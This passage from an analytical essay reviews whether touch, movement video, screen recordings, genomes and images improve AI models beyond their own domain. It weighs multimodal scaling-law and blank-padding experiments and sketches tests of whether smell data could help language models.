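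The opposite direction would be easy to test on a small scale. Tsonis and colleagues let their image network adjust during training so that it would pick up on visual clues to smell, but they report results only on smell tasks. Somebody could check whether the network also became better or worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs. With only about 6,000 training pairs, a large improvement would be surprising.

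## Touch, movement, screen recordings and genomes

University groups with one or two devices made the main smell datasets. Far more money goes to other kinds of data that chatbots have hardly used. Thousands of people record their work with cameras and wearable sensors for robot developers, and investors have backed a company that trains on screen recordings. These cases show what persuades a developer to pay for a new kind of data, and whether a general-purpose model has gained from it.

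### Touch

Tactile sensors can record how hard fingers press on an egg, which a camera can't. Some are small, detailed pads for one fingertip, and others are flexible sheets that cover the whole hand. In *TouchScale*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gloves with 880 pressure sensors each, spread over the fingers and palm. The gloves measure only pressure straight into the hand, so they would miss the sideways pull of a glass starting to slip.

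Until recently, touch datasets were even smaller than smell datasets. Of the human touch datasets from before 2026 that Li and colleagues list with a stated length, the longest is 16 hours, while SmellNet's recordings of single foods total 50 hours. Robot researchers have since begun to collect much more touch data. *Spark-0* (2026) introduced HumanTouch, a dataset recorded with gloves that also fit a robot's hand. *TacClaw-Infinity* (2026) passed 10,000 hours by giving people a handheld gripper with sensors in its fingertips, though the gripper captures less of the hand than a glove does.

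| Dataset | Date | Hours | Recording device |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTouch | December 2025 | 5 | One glove |
| DeskTask-Tac | July 2026 | 37 | Two gloves |
| TouchScale | September 2026 | 500 | Two gloves |
| HumanTouch | October 2026 | 1,000 | Gloves |
| TacClaw-Infinity | October 2026 | over 10,000 | Handheld gripper |

Different gloves give different readings, as electronic noses do, but all gloves measure hands, so Li and colleagues could convert readings from several gloves to the same 12 regions of the hand. Nobody has found an equivalent of those regions for smell. The researchers then had models predict from video which regions were touching something, and compared the predictions with readings from a type of glove that the models had never trained on. The overlap between predicted and real contact, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for a model trained on an earlier 16-hour dataset, 0.18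 with 16 hours of TouchScale and 0.38 with the full TouchScale dataset.

The same team tested whether the recordings help a robot. They started with a published model that controls a robot using camera images, touch readings and written instructions. They trained one copy on TouchScale to predict how the pressure on a hand was about to change, and then on 50 robot demonstrations of each of four tasks. They trained another copy only on the demonstrations. Over 20 attempts at each task, training on TouchScale raised the average success rate from 22.5% to 57.5%. The rate rose from 10% to 60% for telling soft objects from hard ones, from 40% to 70% for moving a bottle cap, from 30% to 60% for moving a test tube, and from 10% to 40% for wiping a whiteboard.

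So the recordings helped, but perhaps not because of touch. TouchScale also contains 500 hours of video from head and wrist cameras, which the second copy was not trained on. A stricter test would have trained that copy on the video without the pressure readings. Also, when the researchers increased the training data from a fifth of TouchScale to all of it, the robot's success rate rose from 30.0% to 57.5%, but its accuracy at predicting touch rose only from 2.87% to 3.31%. Li and colleagues call the role of touch prediction an open question.

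*Spark-0* reports that pretraining on touch substantially improved a robot that had only cameras when it did the task. This is closer to what a remedy for peak data would need, because the benefit remained without the touch sensor, although it was still a benefit for handling objects.

### Movement and first-person video

Web pages and videos explain how to fold a shirt, but they don't record the joint movements a robot has to make. Robot developers used to get this data mainly by steering robots remotely, which is slow and expensive. Many now record people instead. Software finds 21 points on each hand in video from a head-mounted camera, then calculates how a robot hand would have to bend to make the same movement.

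The older public datasets are small by today's standards. Ego4D, a well-known collection of first-person video, has 3,670 hours (*ZEGO*, 2026). NVIDIA researchers used 20,854 hours for *EgoScale* in February 2026, and *DreamDojo* (2026) used 44,000. The robotics company Generalist reports in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it trained a model on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, and that in November 2025 it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By its next model it had over half a million hours, much of it from wearable pincers called "data hands" (*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*). The largest figure comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), which says it pretrained its DYNA-2 model on over 1 million hours of first-person video of people and no robot footage.

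These companies are collecting the data because they sell robots or software for them. Dyna's machines already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats.

More human video does seem to make better robots. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and then trained each on the same robot demonstrations. The average score for completing five difficult tasks, such as drawing liquid into a syringe, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting people's hand movements also fell steadily, and they fitted this scaling law to it:

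L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as hours of video, but that can't be right, because the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. The line would still reach zero at around 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before that.

In that experiment, models with more data might also have done better because they could usefully train for longer. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the number of training steps, the robot data and the demonstrations fixed while increasing the human video from zero to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks improved with each increase in video.

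Gains at the largest scale have been slower. According to *ZEGO*, DYNA-2's average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53% as pretraining data grew from 1,000 to 1 million hours, or about 11 points for each tenfold increase. Dyna talks of reaching 10 million hours, which at the same rate would bring the score to about 64%. Its press release reports a larger rise, from 20% to between 80 and 90%, but that result comes from a single manufacturing task, according to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

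Video may also never teach models well how objects change when people handle them. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next frames of a video from a person's movements, then measured how well the predicted hands and objects overlapped with the real ones. Their main model's scores were heading for a limit of about 0.80 for hands but only 0.57 for objects, on a measure that could register at most about 0.9 for either. For example, the model might put both hands in the right place but draw the paper they were folding in the wrong shape. Making the model four times larger raised the limit for objects by only 0.03.

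Part of the reason is that a hand hides the spot it is touching, and cameras can't record force. Dong and colleagues suggest physics simulators as one source of the missing information. Tactile gloves are another, so touch is a good example of a sense that supplies information that adding more of the existing kinds of data can't.

It is unclear whether any of this helps outside robotics. The broadest result is in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. After one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten simple tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of wallets. Nobody had trained it to learn from a single example. Language models picked up the same ability from large amounts of text, so this is an encouraging sign that movement data can teach general skills, though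 the skills tested were all physical. The *EgoScale* model was built from one that handles images and language. Its developers retrained all its parameters on human video, but they report results only for hands and robots, not whether its language got better or worse.

### Recordings of people using computers

The largest collection consists of screen recordings, which involve no new sense. Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, says in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* that it has 11 million hours of them, including film editing, programming and video games. It trained its model, FDM-1, on part of the collection.

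An agent that operates a computer has to know where to click and what to type. A written guide might tell the reader to crop a photograph, but it leaves out the path of the mouse, the menu that opened in the wrong place and how the user corrected it. Models can already read a screen, but they lack records connecting what was on it with what the user did next, which is a gap in coverage.

Videos don't record keystrokes or clicks, so Standard Intelligence had to infer them. It paid contractors to make 40,000 hours of recordings with every action logged, and used these to train an inverse dynamics model, which works out each action from the frames before and after it. If a "K" appears on the screen, somebody probably pressed the K key. Copying is harder to spot because nothing visible happens until the user pastes, so the model also uses later frames. The company labelled the rest of its videos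 with this model, then trained FDM-1 on them to predict the next key press or mouse movement from only the earlier frames and actions.

The automatic labels were better training data than the contractors' own for most mouse skills, but worse for typing, probably because the labelling model made mistakes. FDM-1 learned to shape a gear in a 3D design program and found a bug in a mock banking app by trying unusual sequences of actions. It also learned to steer a real car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys, using less than an hour of driving data, and did better than a version that wasn't trained on the screen recordings. This is transfer to an unfamiliar task, though people also play many of the games in the recordings by pressing arrow keys in response to moving pictures.

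Researchers have used the same approach to improve agents that operate ordinary computer programs. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) turned 39,000 YouTube videos into 1.52 million labelled steps and continued an agent's pretraining on them. The agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from 9.3% to 15.8%. The starting rate was low, but this is the closest result here to a gain for a general-purpose model, because an agent that can use any program can do many kinds of work. However, the agent improved at what the videos showed, and the test doesn't measure whether it also got better at mathematics or writing.

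Meta wants this data too. Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) reported in April that the company was installing software to log its US employees' clicks and keystrokes, because its models struggled with basics such as dropdown menus. A spokesperson told LeadDev that the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (*Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). Standard Intelligence has raised $75 million, according to its *A Brief Fundraising Update*, and says computing power now limits its progress more than data does.

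### Genomes

DNA is unlike the other candidates because scientists had already recorded it in huge quantities for their own research. It is also easy to turn into tokens, because a DNA sequence is a string written in an alphabet of four chemical letters, called nucleotides. A model can learn to predict the next letter just as a language model predicts the next word.

Evo 2, one of the largest genome models, has up to 40 billion parameters. It trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025), and can take in about a million nucleotides at once. Because there are only four nucleotides, each carries at most 2 bits, compared with 16 for a text token. Applying Epoch AI's adjustment for image tokens would make the whole dataset equivalent to about 1.2 trillion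 text tokens before allowing for repetition between related genomes, compared with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

According to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, biologists can use Evo 2 to predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. Its predecessor, Evo, could complete a gene from its opening stretch. In microbes, genes with related functions often sit next to each other. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes using this pattern by prompting Evo with the DNA around a gene to generate new genes with a similar function. Evo can do this for much the same reason that a language model can guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

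None of this work shows a gain in language or reasoning. Evo 2 was trained on DNA, and the tests in these papers are about genes and proteins. A model could conceivably learn a general skill from DNA, such as tracking connections across a very long sequence, but showing that would take the same kind of controlled comparison as for smell data.

### Why developers collect new data

Developers seem to collect first-person video for what it shows rather than for the number of tokens it adds. Dyna pays for its own footage because ordinary videos seldom show a worker's hands at work from the worker's point of view. At Epoch AI's rate of 22 tokens a second, DYNA-2's million hours come to about 80 billion tokens, or half of one percent of Llama 3's training set. YouTube already holds over 2,000 times as much footage.

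Screen recordings come closer to the scale of text, but their token count, like that of images, depends heavily on the encoder. Standard Intelligence says its encoder fits 100 minutes of video into a million tokens, while ordinary models that handle images and text use that many for one minute. The same 11 million hours could therefore count as 6.6 trillion tokens or 660 trillion. The larger number is more than all the text on the indexed web. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume, even though it has an incentive to emphasize volume.

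Convenience could explain some of the differences in dataset size. Screen recordings were already online, first-person video needs only a camera, and touch and smell need special equipment. But touch data still grew from a handful of hours to more than 10,000 within a year, even though people had to put on gloves or pick up a sensor-equipped gripper to record it. It grew because robots had become good enough that a lack of touch data was holding them back.

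Smell data has no comparable customer yet. Gas alarms and food factories need only small, specialised datasets. A cooking robot that had to work in thousands of different kitchens would need far more varied data, and its developer would have a reason to pay for it whether or not AI companies had run out of internet text.

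## Whether training on images and video makes a model better at anything else

Nobody seems to have tested whether smell readings improve a general-purpose model, but several teams have tested whether images and video do. Images are the best available stand-in for smell because they have almost every advantage a new kind of data could have. They are abundant, a photograph holds more detail than a sniff, and the web supplies hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which help a model connect images with words. If images do little for a model's programming or mathematics, smell readings will probably do less, since they are scarce and hardly any come with a description.

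Images may repeat more of what text already contains than smell data would, because people have written much more about how things look than about how they smell. So if training on images does little to improve a model at other tasks, training on smell probably wouldn't either, though it still could.

### Transfer measured as extra data

One way to put a number on transfer is to ask how much extra data of the target kind would have done the same job. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did this at OpenAI with models that learned from ordinary text first and Python code second. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone, and worked out how much more Python those models would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred and fitted a formula to it:

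D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python the model trained on after the text, both in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Transfer helps most when the target data is scarce. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula estimates that learning from text first is equivalent to about 140 million characters of Python, or about 470 times as much as the model had. (The measured curve in the paper is closer to 1,000 times, so the formula is off by about a factor of two here.) With 300 million characters of Python, the formula gives only about 1.6 times.

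Learning from text first could even do harm when there was plenty of Python to train on. The smallest models, with a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the first stage of training seems to set the parameters in a form that is hard to change in the second. They didn't check whether better training settings would fix it.

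This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a chatbot's text with another modality, because text is the one kind of data that chatbot developers have in abundance. More hopefully, when the amount of Python was fixed, models trained on Python alone stopped improving as they grew, while models trained on text first kept improving. The Python-only models had reached the data limit that worries Sutskever. If training on images helped with text in the same way, developers could keep building larger models after the text ran out.

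Closely related data transfers better. If half of the first-stage data were code in other programming languages, the effective data transferred in the example above would be almost four times as large. Text and Python are also fairly closely related, since code contains many English words. Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python and didn't know whether the same kind of formula would hold for other pairs of data types.

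*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a limit to this picture. Its formula for the loss on the target data includes this expression:

(A/p^α + G) / f^β

Here p is the amount of pretraining data and f is the amount of target data. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but G, the transfer gap, remains. Some pretraining data is too unlike the target for any amount of it to close the gap. G could be large for smell and text, in which case a trillion more smell readings would make little difference.

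### Synergy and competition

Text came before Python in those experiments, but developers usually mix images and text from the start. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, studied mixtures at Meta in more than 250 experiments. They turned seven kinds of data into tokens: text, code, speech, images, molecules, captioned images and transcribed speech. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds, i and j, they proposed this law:

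L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)]/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β

The part in square brackets, divided by two, is the average loss of two separate models, one for each kind of data. C is synergy, the most that training on both kinds together can lower the loss. The last two terms are competition, the loss added because both kinds share one model and one training run. Competition shrinks as the model and dataset grow. Once it falls below C, the mixed model has a lower loss than the separate models' average. Aghajanyan and colleagues call that point the competition barrier.

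The researchers predicted that speech and text would cross the barrier with the least compute at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This was a good test of the law because the model was over four times larger than any they had used to fit it.

But the law predicts an average over both modalities. A mixed model can cross the barrier by getting much better at speech while staying the same or getting slightly worse at text, which would not help a developer who is short of text. The 30-billion-parameter model was also trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far less data for its size than is usual, and this may make synergy easier to find.

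Molecules were the kind of data closest to smell. The researchers wrote each molecule as a string of characters and trained the model to predict it. They mixed molecules only with code, so the experiments don't show whether training on molecules helps with text.

### Half a trillion tokens of pictures

Studies from 2026 give a more direct answer because they measure text separately. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the peak data problem and cites Sutskever on it. The team, from Meta and New York University, includes LeCun as a senior author. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. The models learned to predict the next token of text and to reconstruct images from noise. They used about 1.5 billion parameters on each token.

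A model trained on text and video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model did. One trained on a mixture of video, captioned images and recordings of movement did slightly worse than the text-only model, and one trained on text and captioned images did worst. On a collection of notes that was less like the training text, all the mixtures did worse relative to the text-only model than they had on web text.

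Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions, rather than the images, were making the model worse at predicting text. Captions are short, repetitive and unlike normal prose. They measured how much three sets of captions differed from the web text and found that text prediction suffered more with the sets that differed more. An AI model had rewritten the captions in the most different set to be more informative, and that set also gave the best scores on questions about images. A developer may therefore have to choose between captions that improve a model's understanding of images and captions that don't harm its text prediction.

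The researchers trained models on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens each of text and captioned images, in every combination. Adding text always improved image generation, while adding images hardly affected performance on text. Training on one kind of visual data also improved results on other kinds. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of video, captions or text answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Ordinary video also improved a model's predictions of what a robot would see after a given movement, and navigation data needed to make up only about 1% of the training mixture for these predictions.

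Training on images and video transferred well to visual and physical tasks, but its effect on text was close to zero. Whether images slightly helped or slightly hurt depended on the model's design. In a separate set of runs at 10²¹ operations, a standard model trained on text and images had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model (lower is better). With a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, perplexity was 12.3 with images and 12.0 without.

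### Vision's own appetite for data

Tong and colleagues also repeated Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis separately for text and vision, to find how the best model size and amount of data grow with computing power, C.

| Design | Modality | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Text | C^0.47 | C^0.53 |
| Standard | Vision | C^0.37 | C^0.63 |
| Mixture of experts | Text | C^0.41 | C^0.59 |
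| Mixture of experts | Vision | C^0.36 | C^0.64 |

With ten times as much computing, a standard model needs 3.4 times as much text but 4.3 times as much visual data. The need for visual data relative to text grows roughly as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters, so it would be 51 times as great at a trillion parameters as at a billion. With the mixture-of-experts design, it would be only about ten times as great, which is one reason the researchers recommend that design.

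For peak data, the text rows matter more than the vision rows, because the need for text keeps growing even when a model also trains on images. A developer who adds vision also needs visual data, which video can probably supply.

### Adding one kind of data at a time

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), another Meta team, working with the University of Oxford, kept one kind of data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of other data. They did this for language, image understanding and image generation.

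| Data added | Effect on language | Effect on understanding images | Effect on generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better on every group of tests | Better |
| Image understanding | Slightly worse | – | Better |
| Image generation | About the same | About the same | – |

Training on text improved image generation even when the model had no written prompt to follow. Better reading of instructions can't easily explain this, and the paper presents it as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. But if text and images lead to a shared description of the world, training on images should also improve performance on text at least a little, and in these experiments it didn't.

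The language column shows results from a situation fairly close to that of a developer who has run out of text. Text stayed at 50 billion tokens while the other data grew to four times that amount, and language scores fell slightly. The researchers attribute the drop to the wording of captions, as Tong and colleagues did.

A second experiment suggests that explanation is incomplete. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images, mostly without captions, and varied how complicated the images were. They compared these models with one trained on the text alone.

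| Images in the mixture | Change in text perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Training on blank squares of colour improved the model's English, while training on photographs of the real world made it slightly worse. The researchers argue that training on two modalities always brings some synergy, but that complicated images use up so much of the model's capacity that competition between the modalities outweighs it. This may be right, though the experiment used a small model and a single random seed. The result for video also conflicts with that of Tong and colleagues, who found video neutral or slightly helpful.

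Whatever the cause, the plain backgrounds can't have taught the model anything about the world. Before crediting smell for any future reported improvement in a chatbot, researchers would need to compare the smell readings with meaningless readings in the same format.

The team also tested whether a concept learned in one task carries over to another. They generated simple scenes of coloured shapes and removed one concept, such as yellow, from the image-generation data while keeping it in the questions about images. The model could then answer questions about yellow objects but couldn't draw them. Colours also failed to carry over when they were kept in the image-generation data and removed from the questions, and the tests with shapes gave the same results. But a model trained on size, number and position only through questions could draw them to some extent.

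A model could still have knowledge of a colour in a form it couldn't use yet. With a little training on the missing concept, models that had previously drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than models that had never been trained on it. The reverse wasn't true for colours, as models that had answered questions about yellow didn't learn to draw it any faster.

### Replacing the pictures with blanks

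The cleanest experiment is in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included the images. Both models in a pair trained on the same 250 billion tokens of text and the same 75-billion-token collection of illustrated documents and captioned images, in the same order, but for one model the researchers replaced every image with blank padding of the same length. Both models got the same captions, so the captions can't explain any difference between them.

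The experiment covered six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion parameters used per token. On plain text, blanking out the pictures changed the loss by between −0.095% and +0.128%, with an average of −0.006%. A negative number means the model with blanks did better, so on average the pictures made almost no difference and, if anything, hurt very slightly.

To see how small these differences are, it helps to convert them into computing power. Wu and colleagues fitted the text loss with a curve of this form:

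L = 1.83 + K/C^0.198

C is the computing spent on text and K is a constant. If one model has loss L and the other is 0.1% worse, the second can catch up with this much extra computing:

extra computing = (1 + 0.001 × L/(L − 1.83))^(1/0.198) − 1

| Loss of the better model | Extra computing needed to close a 0.1% gap |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 3.0% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% |
| 3.0 | 1.3% |

The pictures produced no gain in the measured average. Even a reliable gain of 0.1% would have saved a developer only 1 to 3% of the computing bill. The middle row is equivalent to adding roughly 2 billion tokens to 250 billion, if the developer divides the extra computing between parameters and text as the paper recommends.

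The pictures did help with text that accompanied images. On that text, the blank-padding models had a loss 3 to 4% higher at the smallest computing budget and 8.09% higher at the largest, and the gap grew by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in computing. But most of this gap could come from having the image available during the test, which makes a caption much easier to predict. That advantage would not carry over to tasks without images, such as answering a question about contract law.

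The table shows how the largest pair of models scored on text-only tests at the end of training.

| Text-only test | With images | With blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 general language tests | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 52.4 | 53.8 |
| MBPP+ programming | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard reasoning | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Average of spatial tests | 44.3 | 39.9 |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 27.6 | 21.0 |

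General language scores were about equal, with each model ahead on some tests. On spatial tests, such as following directions through a maze made of text characters, the model trained on pictures was 4.4 points ahead. Because these tests contained no images, the lead is the kind of transfer a new modality would have to show.

However, the final scores make the pictures look more helpful than the full set of results does. The researchers tested both models after every 25 billion tokens, and across all 13 tests the model with pictures led by about 1.9 points on average. In three of them, the model with blanks was very slightly ahead. Block-stacking scores varied even more. At 275 billion tokens the two models were almost level, at 10.9 and 10.6, and at 300 billion the scores were 21.8 and 5.9. Each model was also trained only once, so a repeat might give a different lead.

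The gains were most consistent in locating objects, navigating and planning, all of which require keeping track of how things are arranged. They were small or inconsistent in geometry and everyday physics. In block stacking, the model trained on pictures produced fewer plans that obeyed the rules but missed the goal (523, compared with 1,121), but it broke rules more often, typically by trying to pick up a block with another on top of it (882 times, compared with 427). It seems to have been better at working out the final arrangement than the steps needed to reach it.

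So training on pictures improved the model's spatial reasoning, a skill that extends beyond pictures but is closely related to what they show. That improvement is useful, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of text, because more text improves a model at almost everything.

### Reports of larger gains

Some reports are more favourable. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that reinforcement learning on visual tasks also raised its model's scores on text tests. This is evidence of transfer from vision to text, in a much larger model than the ones above. But the model could have learned to reason more carefully from any set of hard problems with checkable answers, with or without pictures. A comparison with a second copy trained for as long on text problems would help show whether the pictures mattered. And because the visual training came after pretraining, the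 result provides little evidence about whether a large stock of recorded images can stand in for a large stock of text.

Even data with no words and no connection to the world may make a language model better. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated patterns on a grid of cells, where a small neural network repeatedly works out each cell's next state from its neighbours. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before training them on ordinary text. For models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, this improved language modelling by up to 6% and made training up to 1.6 times faster. It also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good English.

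If that were generally true, a new kind of data could help a model without sharing any content with text, as long as it had rich patterns. Smell readings might qualify. But it would also be an argument against building sensors, since a computer can generate cellular automata in any quantity for almost nothing.

The result has not held up well. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) starts from a reported 5.7% improvement in perplexity from 164 million tokens of these patterns. When the researchers changed the recipe for the comparison model, which trained only on natural language, it improved enough to match the model trained on the patterns. They also found that models gradually lose what they learned from the patterns once training on natural language begins. The paper concludes that putting all the synthetic data at the start is a poor way to use it, not that the data is useless.

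### When the text has run out

None of the image experiments reproduces the conditions of peak data, in which a developer has used all the good text and has to repeat it. Aghajanyan and colleagues used each document once, and Wu and colleagues seldom repeated any. Tong and colleagues had 520 billion tokens of text for a model that used 1.5 billion parameters at a time, or well over 300 tokens per parameter. Those models weren't short of text, so images had little to make up for.

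There is some reason to think images would help more when text is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues found that transfer helped far more when the target data was scarce, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective data of a language model that was short of text. Wu and colleagues also cite *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024), which found what its title states. Adding other data might also slow overfitting by making the model less likely to memorise the same sentences, and if so, even plain coloured squares might be useful.

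The closest direct test suggests the opposite. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* also limited the amount of natural language and repeated it, and found that repeating the text was still more useful than training on any of the synthetic data it tried. That data was artificial and came before the text, so images mixed in throughout training could do better.

A modest experiment could settle much of this. One model would train on a fixed stock of text, say 10 billion tokens, for as many passes as help, with the strong weight decay that repeated text needs. A second model would get the same text with images mixed in, a third would get blanks in place of the images, and a fourth would get plain coloured squares. If the second model were the only one to do better than the first on ordinary text, the content of the images would explain the improvement. The experiment would need several model sizes, because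 the shortage of text gets worse as models grow.

The other large gap in the evidence is model size. The biggest of the 2026 image experiments used about 3 billion parameters on each token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion. Aghajanyan and colleagues' law implies that competition fades with scale, so larger models could show a benefit that small ones don't. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the text gap stayed near zero over a fortyfold range of model sizes, which is some evidence against a sudden change at larger sizes but can't exclude one.

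### What the results imply for smell

No experiment here used smell, so what follows is inference.

Smell readings would most likely have no measurable effect on a chatbot's general ability. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, training on 75 billion tokens of multimodal data alongside text did not change the text loss. The two main electronic-nose datasets together hold about 10 million readings. Even several thousand times as many would only match the amount of image data that made no difference to text in that experiment.

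A smaller, more specific benefit from smell is plausible. Training on pictures helped with written problems about space, so training on smell might help with written problems about substances, such as which spice can replace another or what a described chemical smell probably means. The mixture questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than guessing would be a good test. A model trained on readings of real mixtures might answer them better, even when given only text.

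The experiments with coloured shapes suggest some caution even there. What a model learned about colours did not transfer from one task to another without further training, and a smell is more like a colour than like a position or a number. Training on smell readings might likewise give a model a head start that shows only after it has practised on written questions about smells.

How the readings are collected would matter too. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small models on pictures and recordings of digits. Some answers depended on the picture or the recording alone, while others required adding the two digits. The models learned to add only from examples that paired a picture with a recording, and they made no progress on addition until they had about 2,900 distinct pairs and had seen about 40,000 in total, counting repeats. Unpaired examples helped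 with the other answers, and helped more once the models had enough pairs to connect pictures with recordings.

By that standard, a wall-mounted electronic nose that records air all day, with no record of what is in the room, would be a poor source of training data. New York Smells has 7,000 readings paired with photographs, more than the threshold of 2,900, but telling a city's smells apart is much harder than adding two digits, so the threshold for smell would presumably be higher.

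Training on paired data can make a model slightly worse if it later has to work without the sensor. When Ma and Narayanan hid one modality during the test, models that had trained on more pairs did slightly worse on answers that could be found in either modality, probably because they had learned to rely on both. An ordinary chatbot has no smell sensor, so training it on text and smell together could leave it a little worse at things it would otherwise have learned from the text.

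Developers would also be tempted to add smell to a finished language model, because that is much cheaper than training a new one. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes "vision laziness", in which models that receive images late in training learn less from them and rely on what they already learned from language. A language model given smell data late might likewise predict from its text training that a kitchen smells of onions and coffee, whatever its sensor detected.

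Smell researchers could copy the blank-padding design cheaply. They would take an existing collection of smell readings with written descriptions, train one small language model on the pairs and another on the same descriptions with the readings blanked out, and test both on text-only questions. If the first model did better on questions about mixtures, that would be the first evidence that training on smell readings can improve a model's answers when it has no sensor input. An improvement in mathematics would be far more surprising, and would need to be checked against a third model, trained on random numbers in place of the readings, to see whether the smell data caused it.
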